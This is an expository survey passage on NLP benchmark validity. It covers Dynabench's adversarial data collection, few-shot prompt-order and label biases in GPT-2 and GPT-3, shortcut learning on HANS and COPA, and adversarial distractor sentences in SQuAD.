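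To have adequate statistical power, a test needs enough items to detect differences that matter. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 81% cuts a model's errors by 5%, as does a rise from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl say that the smaller rise takes two orders of magnitude more items to detect, but the usual formula gives a factor of about 12. In that formula, the number of items needed is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *p* is the accuracy and *d* the difference. The factor is smaller because scores near 100% vary less by chance. Either way, tests become more expensive as models improve. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 items with ten annotations each would cost over $1 million, a large sum for a dataset but much less than the estimated $10 million or more for GPT-3.

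Finally, a benchmark should not favour models with harmful social biases. Bowman and Dahl suggest also scoring every model on separate bias tests. SuperGLUE already requires a gender bias test, but most papers that report SuperGLUE results omit the score. Requiring a measurement evidently does not guarantee that researchers will publish it, which is also a problem for Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proposal.

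### Dynabench and the moving target

Facebook's AI researchers and their collaborators proposed replacing the fixed test with one that changes as models improve. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a website that extends the method of Adversarial NLI to several tasks. Each new round starts from the best current models, which researchers may have trained on the examples that fooled earlier ones.

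A fixed benchmark stops being useful once models reach the top scores, as had happened with GLUE. Dynabench's tests are meant to get harder as models improve. The platform also reports how often people fool a model, a rate that should fall as models get better.

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
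| Sentiment | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

Kiela and colleagues conclude from these rates that language processing "is far from solved". The rates show that people can find many errors when they try, but not how often a model fails in ordinary use. They also depend on who is trying and how hard. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing the tasks, since the models and websites differed.

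The best evidence for the method comes from hate speech detection. Over four rounds, trained analysts wrote examples to fool the model, and for about half of the entries in the last three rounds they also made a small edit that reversed the label. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a set of diagnostic tests created separately from Dynabench, and beat the models originally evaluated on it, so training on these examples also helped outside Dynabench.

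Kiela and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. Because annotators might concentrate on one weakness until later models lose abilities that earlier ones had, Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on every past round and on good fixed datasets. Text written to trick a model may be unnatural, and for the sentiment task they found that workers produced more varied examples when editing sentences from real reviews. Each example costs about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, but may remain useful for longer. They admit that they cannot guarantee their method will account for future models, but they hope that several different models together will have much the same weaknesses.

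Bowman and Dahl criticise Dynabench, and Bowman's objection to testing models on another model's errors applies to it. They add that researchers could raise scores on such a test by making a model different from the attacked model but no better, for instance by avoiding the attacked model's pretraining data. Filtering can also remove every item that tests a skill the attacked model already has, so a new model that lacked the skill would not score lower.

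The underlying disagreement is about what a test is for. Kiela and colleagues are much less interested in the average case than in the worst case, which matters when a system deals with people in critical situations. Bowman and Dahl want to know how well a model does a task overall, which requires a fair sample. They would allow occasional contests in which people try to break several systems, alongside an ordinary benchmark.

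### Better tests or different ones?

Raji and colleagues reject both kinds of repair if the result is still meant to measure general ability. They write that the cure for the museum "is not to add more rooms". They would keep benchmarks for concrete, limited tasks and study broader abilities by other means, such as systematic test suites, error analysis, and ablation (removing a component to find out what it contributed). Their examples include the adversarial version of the argument test ARCT.

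The two camps are closer than this suggests. Bowman commented on a draft of the paper by Raji and colleagues, which quotes Bowman and Dahl on how the field neglects validity. Bowman and Dahl also limit each benchmark to one well-defined task, one variety of language and one subject area. Raji and colleagues would find it hard to object to a set of reading questions about English Wikipedia that met all four of Bowman and Dahl's requirements, as long as nobody called it a measure of language understanding. Dynabench removes the ceiling on scores but does not answer the criticism about choosing tasks, since its four initial tasks were selected no more systematically than GLUE's.

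They still disagree over whether performance on limited tasks can be evidence of something broader. Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a score is meaningful if it predicts performance elsewhere, whatever the reasons for choosing the tasks. Bowman and Dahl come close to this when they say that a clear improvement on a valid benchmark should carry over to any other valid and reasonable test of the same task and domain. This definition is somewhat circular because it relies on the other tests being valid, but it turns the dispute into something researchers can measure.

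The results on HANS partly support this reply, because pretrained models with clearly higher MultiNLI scores generally did better on HANS too. But a model's score on one task can be a very poor predictor of its score on another, as GPT-3's very different results on COPA and Word-in-Context show.

Leaderboards also have practical benefits. Linzen criticizes them but thinks that a shared score lets some groups build tests while others build models, and he wants to change the leaderboard rather than abolish it. According to work that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite, critics may also exaggerate how much researchers tune their systems to a private test set by submitting repeatedly.

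### The same criticism since 2024

Critics now apply these arguments to newer models and tests. After Stanford University's 2024 AI Index prompted headlines about AI beating humans at basic tasks, *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* objected that outperforming people on a benchmark named after an ability does not mean outperforming them at the ability itself. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, argues that benchmark scores are highly unsuitable for measuring general competence, partly because of limits inherent in benchmarking. This general argument can show that a high score is not enough to establish competence, but finding how far a particular score misleads requires comparing it with performance on other tasks.

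In 2021, the worst consequences Raji and colleagues could point to were mostly exaggerated marketing and the risk that companies would use a good average score to justify releasing an unsafe product. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarking practice. It addresses policymakers and auditors as well as developers, because people increasingly rely on benchmarks for assurance that AI systems are safe.

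Some researchers have turned to other methods, as Raji and colleagues recommended. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), which cites the museum paper, discusses trials in which an AI system attempts a long task under real conditions while the experimenters describe what it does. Such a trial is closer to actual use than a set of short questions. But it often consists of a single attempt, so it is a poor way to compare two systems, which is what researchers invented leaderboards to do.

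Averages remain hard to interpret even when every test is supposed to measure the same skill. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's 2026 comparison, OLMo 3 32B averages 75.5% across MultiNLI and Adversarial NLI, and Grok 4.7 averages 74.9%, so they would look equally good at natural language inference on a leaderboard. But OLMo scores about 17 points higher on MultiNLI, and Grok scores about 16 points higher on Adversarial NLI. Grok was tested on fewer items, which makes each of its scores uncertain by about two points, far too little to explain these gaps.

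## Superficial cues in few-shot prompting, 2021–2022

Few-shot prompting meets Linzen's condition that models not be fine-tuned on the benchmark. Brown and colleagues had presented it as a way to avoid shortcuts, because the model's weights stay fixed and so cannot adapt to a narrow dataset. Experiments in 2021 and 2022 only partly supported this claim. Prompted models had little opportunity to learn a dataset's cues, but they reacted to superficial features of the prompt, such as which example came last. When researchers fine-tuned a model on a few dozen prompted examples, it relied almost completely on word overlap.

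### Prompting with and without training

Researchers used the term "prompt-based" for two methods. Brown and colleagues' argument fully applies only to few-shot prompting, which leaves the model's weights fixed. In the other method, prompt-based fine-tuning, researchers rewrite each labelled example as a text with a blank and update the weights so that the model fills the blank correctly.

In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on natural language inference (NLI) items rewritten as fill-in-the-blank prompts. For example, the premise "The managers near the scientist resigned" and the hypothesis "The scientist resigned" became "The managers near the scientist resigned? ___, the scientist resigned." The model's probabilities for "yes", "maybe" and "no" in the blank stand for entailment, neutral and contradiction.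 RoBERTa learned to fill blanks in pretraining, so it can answer before any fine-tuning and needs no new classification layer.

Fine-tuning on such texts still fits the model's weights to a dataset, though only to a very small part of it. So even if a model trained this way uses a shortcut, GPT-3 would not necessarily use it too.

### Biases towards particular answers

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3, with 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters, without changing the models' weights. One of the tasks was SST-2, which uses film reviews and is part of GLUE. In one prompt for the smallest GPT-3, a complaint about a Disney sequel came before praise for a quiet independent film, and the model got 88.5% of the test sentences right. Swapping the two examples lowered its accuracy to 51.3%, which is close to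 chance. With four examples, changing the order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

Zhao and colleagues traced this instability to three biases. One is the model's tendency to give whichever answer is most common among the examples. They saw this on LAMA, a test of factual knowledge in which the model completes statements such as "Obama was born in". The smallest GPT-3 repeated the answer to one of the four examples in 50.2% of its completions, although a repeat was correct for only 24.7% of the items.

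The model also tends to repeat the most recent answers in the prompt. When given three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, it called nearly 90% of the test sentences negative.

GPT-3 tends to answer with words that are common in its training text. In a task with 14 equally common topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often it chose a topic had a correlation of 0.67 with how often the topic's name occurs in ordinary text.

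### Calibration on one example

These biases mostly shift all of a model's answers in one direction, so Zhao and colleagues tried to measure and remove the shift. They put a meaningless test input, such as "N/A", after the solved examples and recorded the probability of each label. An unbiased model would give "positive" and "negative" 50% each. With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%.

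They then divided the probabilities for every real test item by these figures:

score(*label*) = *p*(*label* | test item) / *p*(*label* | "N/A")

Suppose GPT-3 rates a review as 55% positive and 45% negative, and a meaningless input as 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. Without calibration, the answer for the review is "positive". Calibration divides the review's probabilities by those for the meaningless input, which gives 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 for "positive" and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18 for "negative", so the answer changes to "negative". The review now has to exceed 61.8% instead of 50% to count as positive. In their experiments, the researchers averaged the probabilities from three meaningless inputs.

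The table shows accuracy with four examples in the prompt, averaged over five random sets of examples. AG News tests whether a model can sort news stories into four topics.

| Task | 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion, calibrated | 175 billion | 175 billion, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 59.1 | 79.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| AG News | 43.3 | 71.1 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| CommitmentBank | 43.5 | 54.2 | 45.2 | 60.7 |
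| RTE | 44.0 | 54.5 | 58.7 | 60.4 |

Calibration uses no labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt, so a model cannot learn to recognise news topics from it. The small model must already have been able to tell apart many of the stories it had misclassified. On RTE, where chance is 50%, calibration brought the small model only to 54.5%, so correcting its bias towards one answer revealed little ability to judge entailment.

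The biases could also hide the effect of scale. With no examples, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 44.7% on AG News, and the largest, with 65 times as many parameters, scored 43.9%. After calibration, they scored 63.2% and 73.9%, respectively.

### The order of the examples

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) studied the order of examples more systematically, testing four sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-3 on eleven classification tasks. For most tasks, they used five sets of four solved examples and ran each set in all 24 possible orders. Because of the cost, they ran the largest GPT-3 on only 12 orders of two sets. They scored every prompt on 256 test items.

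The table gives mean accuracy and standard deviation. Subj is a test of whether a sentence is subjective or objective.

| Model and parameters | SST-2 | Subj | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion | 58.9 ± 7.8 | 52.1 ± 0.7 | 49.7 ± 2.7 |
| GPT-2, 0.3 billion | 61.0 ± 13.2 | 54.4 ± 7.9 | 48.8 ± 2.6 |
| GPT-2, 0.8 billion | 74.5 ± 10.3 | 56.4 ± 9.1 | 53.2 ± 2.0 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 66.8 ± 10.8 | 59.7 ± 10.4 | 55.0 ± 1.4 |
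| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 78.0 ± 10.7 | 49.1 ± 2.9 | 48.6 ± 1.9 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 93.9 ± 0.6 | 71.2 ± 7.3 | 70.8 ± 2.8 |

The largest model did well on film reviews with almost any prompt, but its accuracy on Subj still varied a lot, so increasing model size did not solve the problem on every task. A small standard deviation can also result from consistently poor accuracy. The smallest GPT-2 was very stable on Subj because it was close to chance whatever the order of the examples.

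No order of the examples in the prompt was good for every model. One order gave the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 an accuracy of 88.7% but the next smaller version 51.6%. When Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the two GPT-3 models had a correlation of only 0.05. Comparing two models on a single prompt therefore partly measures which model the prompt suits. Adding more examples raised accuracy but did not remove the variation.

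Most of the bad prompts made a model give one label far too often, as Zhao and colleagues' explanation predicts. But when Lu and colleagues calibrated the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, average accuracy rose while the differences between example orders stayed large. A constant bias towards one answer therefore can't be the whole explanation.

They also found a way to choose good orders without labelled test items. The model writes new sentences in the style of the examples and labels them under each order. The researchers then compute the entropy of the labels for each order, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of sentences that received a given label. If an order leads the model to label 90% of the sentences positive, the entropy is 0.33, using natural logarithms. If the labels split evenly, it is 0.69, the maximum for two labels. Keeping the four orders with the highest entropy improved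 accuracy by an average of 13% relative to the mean over all orders. The accuracy of the 0.8-billion-parameter GPT-2 on SST-2 rose from 74.5% to 84.8%. The method should work best when the true labels are fairly balanced, as they are in SST-2.

On RTE, even using the correct answers to choose the prompt order did little for the smaller models. Lu and colleagues picked the four orders with the highest scores, but the five smaller models still averaged only 53.4% to 58.2%. The researchers suggest that no good prompt may exist for models of this size on this task. The largest GPT-3 averaged 70.8% over all the orders, far above what the smaller models averaged on their best four.

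### Examples with random labels

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues treated the use of examples in a prompt as a kind of learning that grows with scale. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) tested what models take from the examples by labeling them at random, so a negative review might be labeled positive. Accuracy fell only slightly across classification and multiple-choice tasks. It depended more on whether the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format to follow. Even examples labeled with random English words, which did not reveal the possible labels, worked better than examples with no labels.

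Randomly labelled examples don't show which label belongs with which input. If a model still sorts reviews correctly after reading such examples, it must have learned to do so in pretraining, and the prompt mainly identifies the task. This weakens the idea that the models learned new tasks from a handful of examples. But it supports Brown and colleagues' position on shortcuts, because a model that makes little use of the labels is unlikely to learn from them to associate "not" with contradiction.

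### Megatron-Turing NLG on HANS

In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) agreed that fine-tuned models can discover and exploit spurious correlations in narrow datasets. They tested more directly how far prompting avoids this, using HANS, the challenge set for the overlap heuristics.

Each prompt asked whether the hypothesis was true or false, and the model's answer was whichever word it gave the higher probability. The solved examples came from a separate set of items built from the same 30 templates. Unless they state otherwise, the researchers left out examples from the test item's own template, so the model could not copy the answer to a sentence of the same form.

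| Model | Parameters | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 54.8 | 49.9 | 49.8 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 51.6 | 60.0 | 73.2 |

GPT-2 never did much better than chance, however many examples it received. Megatron-Turing NLG also started near chance but improved greatly with examples, and its later training checkpoints did better than earlier ones.

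Smith and colleagues found that part of this improvement had little to do with grammar. Without examples, the model gave the words "True" and "False" a combined probability of only 70% on average, and it strongly favoured one of them. Two examples raised the combined probability to 100% and reduced the bias. When both examples were entailed pairs, accuracy was 73%, compared with 70.2% otherwise. A model can't learn how entailed pairs differ from others from two examples with the same label, so the 2.8-point difference must come from correcting its bias. With more examples and a shifted threshold between the two answers, accuracy reached 78.6%.

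Smith and colleagues then stopped filtering the examples by template. Adding examples made it more likely that one would have the same grammatical form as the test item, and accuracy rose substantially. When they kept the forms different, more examples tended to lower accuracy, except in the largest and most thoroughly trained model versions. They conclude that prompting does not automatically prevent overfitting to a narrow set of examples. This qualifies the finding about random labels, because the content of the examples clearly mattered on HANS. A model could already judge film reviews from pretraining, but perhaps needed more help with HANS's odd sentences.

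They also report accuracy for each template, using 32 examples in the prompt and correcting for the model's bias towards one answer. The table averages these figures for each heuristic and shows them next to McCoy and colleagues' results for BERT.

| Heuristic | Entailed: BERT | Entailed: Megatron-Turing NLG | Not entailed: BERT | Not entailed: Megatron-Turing NLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 64 | 16 | 98 |
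| Subsequence | 99 | 84 | 4 | 61 |
| Constituent | 98 | 76 | 16 | 70 |

Megatron-Turing NLG scored 97.5% on examples with swapped subjects and objects, but it answered "entailment" more often when the hypothesis appeared word for word in the premise. This raised its scores on subsequences that were entailed and lowered them on those that were not. Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that the model relies at least partly on overlap between the premise and hypothesis.

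The hardest template pairs sentences such as "The professors heard the artist performed" with "The professors heard the artist", and the model was right on 26% of these pairs. People also have trouble with such sentences. But the model was right on only 46% of items like "The secretary and the lawyers called the president", which plainly entails that the secretary called the president.

The comparison with BERT is unequal because Megatron-Turing NLG had examples from HANS in its prompt, while BERT had trained only on MultiNLI. BERT did better still when its training included 30,000 such examples. Megatron-Turing NLG had only a few dozen and, in most of the experiments, none from the test item's own template.

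Smith and colleagues found that performance on HANS rose with model size and training, as ordinary benchmark scores do. They therefore think that benchmarks taken together correlate well with language understanding despite their spurious cues, a conclusion that favours the defenders of benchmarks. Two models, even with several saved versions of one, are weak evidence for such a general claim. But the result does show that a model can improve on a test where the overlap rule scores only 50%.

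### Fine-tuning on a few prompted examples

Fine-tuning on small numbers of prompted examples had a much worse effect. Utama and colleagues trained RoBERTa large on 16 to 512 examples per label from MultiNLI, SNLI or the Quora questions. They tested it on new items from the same dataset and on a challenge set of sentence pairs that share many words: HANS for MultiNLI, the Scramble Test for SNLI and PAWS for the Quora questions. The table gives F1 in the two columns on questions and accuracy in the others. F1 combines the share of duplicates a model finds with the share of its "duplicate" answers that are right.

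| Training | MultiNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 62.6 | 49.7 | 64.7 | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| 512 examples per label | 84.3 | 54.8 | 88.1 | 50.1 | 82.1 | 29.6 |
| 512 per label, with a penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 87.6 | 55.4 | 81.5 | 37.1 |

On all three tasks, training raised the ordinary score and lowered the challenge score. The change was greatest on HANS's lexical overlap items, where accuracy fell below 10% on non-entailed pairs and reached 100% on entailed pairs. Varying training length made little difference, so the number of examples appears to have been the cause.

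Utama and colleagues say that the untrained model did better on HANS than on MultiNLI, but chance is 50% on HANS, which has two labels, and about 33% on MultiNLI, which has three. The model's scores, 62.6% on HANS and 51.1% on MultiNLI, are both about a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect score. The untrained model was therefore mediocre on both, and training made it good at MultiNLI but worse at HANS.

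The third row of the table tests whether the model was forgetting something useful. The researchers added a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values:

*L* = α*L*<sub>task</sub> + (1 − α)(λ/2) Σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>\*)²

Here *L*<sub>task</sub> is the ordinary training loss, θ<sub>i</sub> is a weight, θ<sub>i</sub>\* is its pretrained value, and α and λ set the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the model regained five to eight points on the challenge sets and lost less than two points on the ordinary tests. RoBERTa had evidently acquired some resistance to the overlap heuristic in pretraining and lost part of it in fine-tuning.

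Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, found the same weakness after even less training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa large on 16 MultiNLI examples per label (48 in all). It correctly classified 98.7% of the entailed HANS items but only 7.4% of the non-entailed ones. Pairs whose words overlap completely make up well under 1% of MultiNLI, so the 48 examples probably contained none. The model may have generalized from a weaker association between shared words and entailment, or training may have strengthened a tendency it already had.

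The researchers found that shuffling the words of the HANS items changed accuracy little, and they infer that the model hardly relied on meaning. This inference fits the results for the version trained on MultiNLI. But another version, trained on SNLI, scored 57.0% on non-entailed lexical overlap items with normal word order and 16.7% after shuffling, so it must have used word order on many of them. Its scores on these items also varied widely between runs.

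Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda checked Brown and colleagues' argument most directly, using COPA, the test of causes and effects. They used the items from the 2019 study of COPA, which classed items as easy if a model could pick the answer without reading the premise and the rest as hard.

| Training examples | Items with cues in the answers | Items without |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79.1 | 77.4 |
| 16 | 77.0 | 77.4 |
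| 32 | 77.7 | 76.8 |
| 64 | 80.2 | 78.1 |
| 96 | 83.7 | 80.4 |
| 100 | 84.6 | 80.0 |

With up to 32 training examples, RoBERTa did about equally well on COPA items with and without superficial cues, but with about 100 it did better on those with cues. The items stayed the same, so differences in their difficulty do not readily explain the growing gap. As Brown and colleagues would expect, a few dozen examples seem too few to teach a model which words predict the right answer in COPA, even when training changes the model's weights.

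The researchers also looked for cues that link the premise with the answers. They shuffled the words in COPA's answers, and RoBERTa still scored 78%. On the items that most of these RoBERTa models had missed, the prompt-based model was right only 54% to 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because people can also use an association between a cancelled party and the flu to find a plausible cause. RoBERTa had also already got the remaining items wrong, so Bowman's objection to tests made from a model's errors may apply.

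The paper's results on MultiNLI are harder to interpret. A RoBERTa model that saw only the hypotheses scored 90.1%, far above the 53.9% that Gururangan and colleagues had reported. The same method scored 71.9% on SNLI, where earlier studies had found stronger cues. The paper does not explain the high MultiNLI score, and its division of MultiNLI into items with and without cues depends on it.

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) proposes measuring reliance on overlap by subtracting accuracy on items where the overlap heuristic fails from accuracy on items where it works. On HANS, the difference is 91 points for RoBERTa after 48 MultiNLI examples and about minus two for Megatron-Turing NLG with 32 examples in its prompt. The measure can miss some reliance on overlap, because correcting the model's bias towards one answer pushes the difference towards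 zero. Megatron-Turing NLG was still less accurate on hypotheses copied word for word from the premise.

### What sensitivity to prompts shows about ability

Cues in a dataset usually raise a model's score, as they did for BERT on the argument test ARCT, while cues in a prompt usually lower it. The label of the last example in a prompt doesn't help predict whether the next review is positive, so a model that always repeated it would score 50% on a balanced test with two labels. A model that reaches 88.5% on film reviews must therefore be using the reviews, and that score remains evidence of ability even though another order of the prompt's examples gives 51.3%. The low score is ambiguous, because failing with one prompt does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

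High scores are less trustworthy when researchers try many prompts and report the best. With 256 test items, an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about three points, so the best few of 24 orders of the prompt examples could score several points above chance by luck. Such luck may account for much of the smaller models' gains from their best orders on RTE. Lu and colleagues also note that choosing a prompt with a labelled development set is no longer true few-shot prompting, because it uses extra labelled data.

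Sensitivity to the order of examples is still a defect. A person who had understood that the task was to judge film reviews would not call most of them negative because the last example was negative. Users who write a single prompt cannot know whether it is a good one. Sceptics could fairly conclude that these models did not reliably apply what they had learned, but the experiments give less support to the conclusion that they had learned nothing to apply. On film reviews, order made almost no difference to the largest GPT-3 model. On RTE, the smaller models failed with every order, and only the largest did clearly better than chance.

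### The same checks on newer models

The order of examples in a prompt still affects results. *Order Matters* (2025), which compares the effects of choosing and ordering examples, finds that good examples often give weak results in a poor order and that universally good orders are hard to identify. Bias towards one answer also persists. Muse Glimmer, for example, is biased towards one label on MultiNLI.

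Madaan and colleagues found that the Llama 3.1 and Mistral models they tested needed examples to do well on HANS, as Megatron-Turing NLG had. GPT-4o did slightly better without examples than Megatron-Turing NLG had with examples and a shifted threshold. But GPT-4o had extensive further training after pretraining, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

Fine-tuning on little data remains risky. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MultiNLI. The models did far better on non-entailed HANS items than RoBERTa had after 48 examples, but still worse than random guessing.

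## How defenders of scaling answered, 2020–2022

Some who answered the sceptics, such as Brown and colleagues at OpenAI and the essayist Gwern Branwen, expected larger models to keep gaining general abilities. Others only objected that researchers were describing language models as weaker than they were. Bowman, who called this underclaiming, belongs mainly to the second group. He complained that many claims about what models could not do were based on old models or on no experiment at all. He expected cheaper computation to bring further gains from larger training runs, but saw no reason to believe that scale would satisfactorily resolve models' racial and gender biases.

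### Distracting sentences in SQuAD

Bowman's main example is an experiment from before BERT. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) has 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a stretch of words from the paragraph. The usual score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If *P* is the share of the system's words that are in the right answer and *R* is the share of the right answer's words that the system gave, F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A system that answers "Elway" when the right answer is "John Elway" has *P* = 1 and *R* = 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67.

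Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, appended to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. When asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading system correctly answered John Elway. After the researchers added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered Jeff Dean.

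They produced such sentences in four steps:

1. Change the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, here "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
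4. Have five crowd workers correct the grammar, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer.

Each question had up to five candidate sentences. AddSent, the harsher test, scored a system on whichever sentence produced its worst answer, while AddOneSent used one sentence picked at random. The average F1 of 16 published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on AddSent.

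AddSent somewhat exaggerates the effect of the distraction, because one mistake in five attempts counts as failure. A reader who made a careless error on 5% of paragraphs would fail at least one of five versions 23% of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>). Crowd workers scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent, the random version, which is therefore the fairer comparison. The best system on ordinary SQuAD, a ReasoNet ensemble, still dropped from 81 to 50 on AddOneSent. It had evidently learned to look for words shared with the question, much as BERT later did on HANS.

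### Later scores on the same test

Bowman compared ReasoNet with two pretrained models, using scores that Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) had measured for *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*.

| Test | ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | BERT base (2018) | XLNet base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| AddSent | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| AddOneSent | 50 | 72 | 77 |

The error rate on AddSent fell from 61% to 31% in two years. Bowman concluded that there was no reason to expect current systems to fail as often as those of 2017, or in the same ways.

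He is right about the number, but his claim about a difference in kind is less secure. XLNet still lost 12 points to a single random sentence, while the crowd workers lost about three. A milder form of the same weakness would produce these scores.

Bowman said he knew of no results from newer models, but *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) had reported some for RoBERTa. On AddOneSent, RoBERTa large's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 70.3%. BERT large fell from 82.5% to 64.6%, and Match-LSTM, one of the systems from 2017, fell from 60.8% to 30.0%. The newer models lost about half as many points as Match-LSTM. The study also illustrates Bowman's warning about tests built from a model's errors. BERT large scored 55.9% on sentences chosen to fool it and 61.6% on sentences chosen to fool XLNet.

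Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019) reported a less favourable result for BERT in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*. They trained BERT base on about half of SQuAD and tested it on adversarial examples that included Jia and Liang's. Its F1 fell 34 points, from 82.7 to 48.8, while two older systems trained the same way lost 35 and 37. On this evidence, BERT was better than its predecessors but hardly less vulnerable. Its score may be so much lower than in Bowman's table because the training set was smaller and the test items were selected differently.

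Zhou, Huang and Zhu also found that fixing one weakness could create another. After training only on adversarial examples in which the meaning had changed, BERT scored 77.8 on new examples of that kind. But it scored 26.4 on paragraphs and questions in which synonyms replaced some of the words, compared with 73.1 after training on ordinary SQuAD.

Random variation is a further reason for caution. Zhou, Nie and colleagues trained each model ten times with different random seeds and found that scores on diagnostic tests varied far more than scores on standard ones. They explain this by splitting the variance of a model's accuracy. If *C*<sub>i</sub> is 1 when the model gets item *i* right and 0 otherwise, then for *N* items

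Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) [ Σ Var(*C*<sub>i</sub>) + 2 Σ<sub>i<j</sub> Cov(*C*<sub>i</sub>, *C*<sub>j</sub>) ]

The second sum is large when items resemble one another, because a small change in the model then flips many answers at once. They found that this sum accounted for most of the instability. On AddSent, the normalised spread of BERT's scores was 2.6 times that on SQuAD. Chance might therefore explain part of the five-point difference between BERT and XLNet, but not the 30-point difference between ReasoNet and XLNet.

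### The delay before anyone analyses a model

Bowman thought that outdated evidence was common. He randomly selected ten papers on pretrained models from the model-analysis track of NAACL 2021, a leading conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. The median delay between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. A similar check of another conference later that year found a median delay of two years.

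A reader of the literature would therefore compare the newest models' successes with the failures of much older ones. Bowman grants that careful analysis takes time and that researchers trying to reproduce a known effect have a reason to use old models. But methods designed for BERT usually work on RoBERTa and DeBERTa without modification, and the results can be very different. On SuperGLUE's version of the Winograd pronoun puzzles, BERT scored slightly below chance and DeBERTa scored 96%.

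Ten papers are a small sample, though the second count supports the same conclusion. A sceptic could also draw the opposite one from the delay, because if analysts need two or three years to find a model's weaknesses, the newest model will always look better than it is. In either case, the remedy is to run the old diagnostic tests on new models.

Bowman proposed that papers reporting a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the researchers had designed the test to trick it or a similar model. He deliberately proposed no such rule for successes because, he argued, researchers usually check whether an earlier success still holds for new models but seldom recheck failures.

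His examples of poor citation include Linzen's 2020 paper, which used Jia and Liang's experiment as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Another is the 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, which still called the 16 systems state of the art two years after the experiment.

Bowman found a similar problem in how researchers cited a theoretical argument. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, because it has access only to the form of language. Bowman accepted this if meaning is defined as a relation between language and something outside it. By that definition, a translation program that built a detailed internal model of the world from text alone would still not have learned meaning. The argument therefore has no bearing on how well such a program translates, yet other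 researchers cited it as if it were an experimental finding about performance. One paper cited it to motivate a new training technique, which could not have helped because the model would still have learned from text alone.

### Robustness from pretraining

Defenders could also point to evidence that pretrained models depended less on one dataset. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2020 that pretrained models such as BERT and RoBERTa lost much less accuracy than older kinds of network when the test data came from a different source than the training data. They also found that more varied pretraining data could improve robustness but that larger models were not necessarily more robust, so their results support pretraining on large amounts of text more clearly than they support increasing model size.

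Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested whether progress on SQuAD carried over to other ordinary text. They repeated SQuAD's original procedure to write new questions about Wikipedia, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews, and ran more than 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard on them. For a demanding human baseline, the researchers answered about 1,000 questions per test set themselves, after practising on 500 and comparing their answers with the official ones.

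| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia questions | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, one version | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |
| BERT large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
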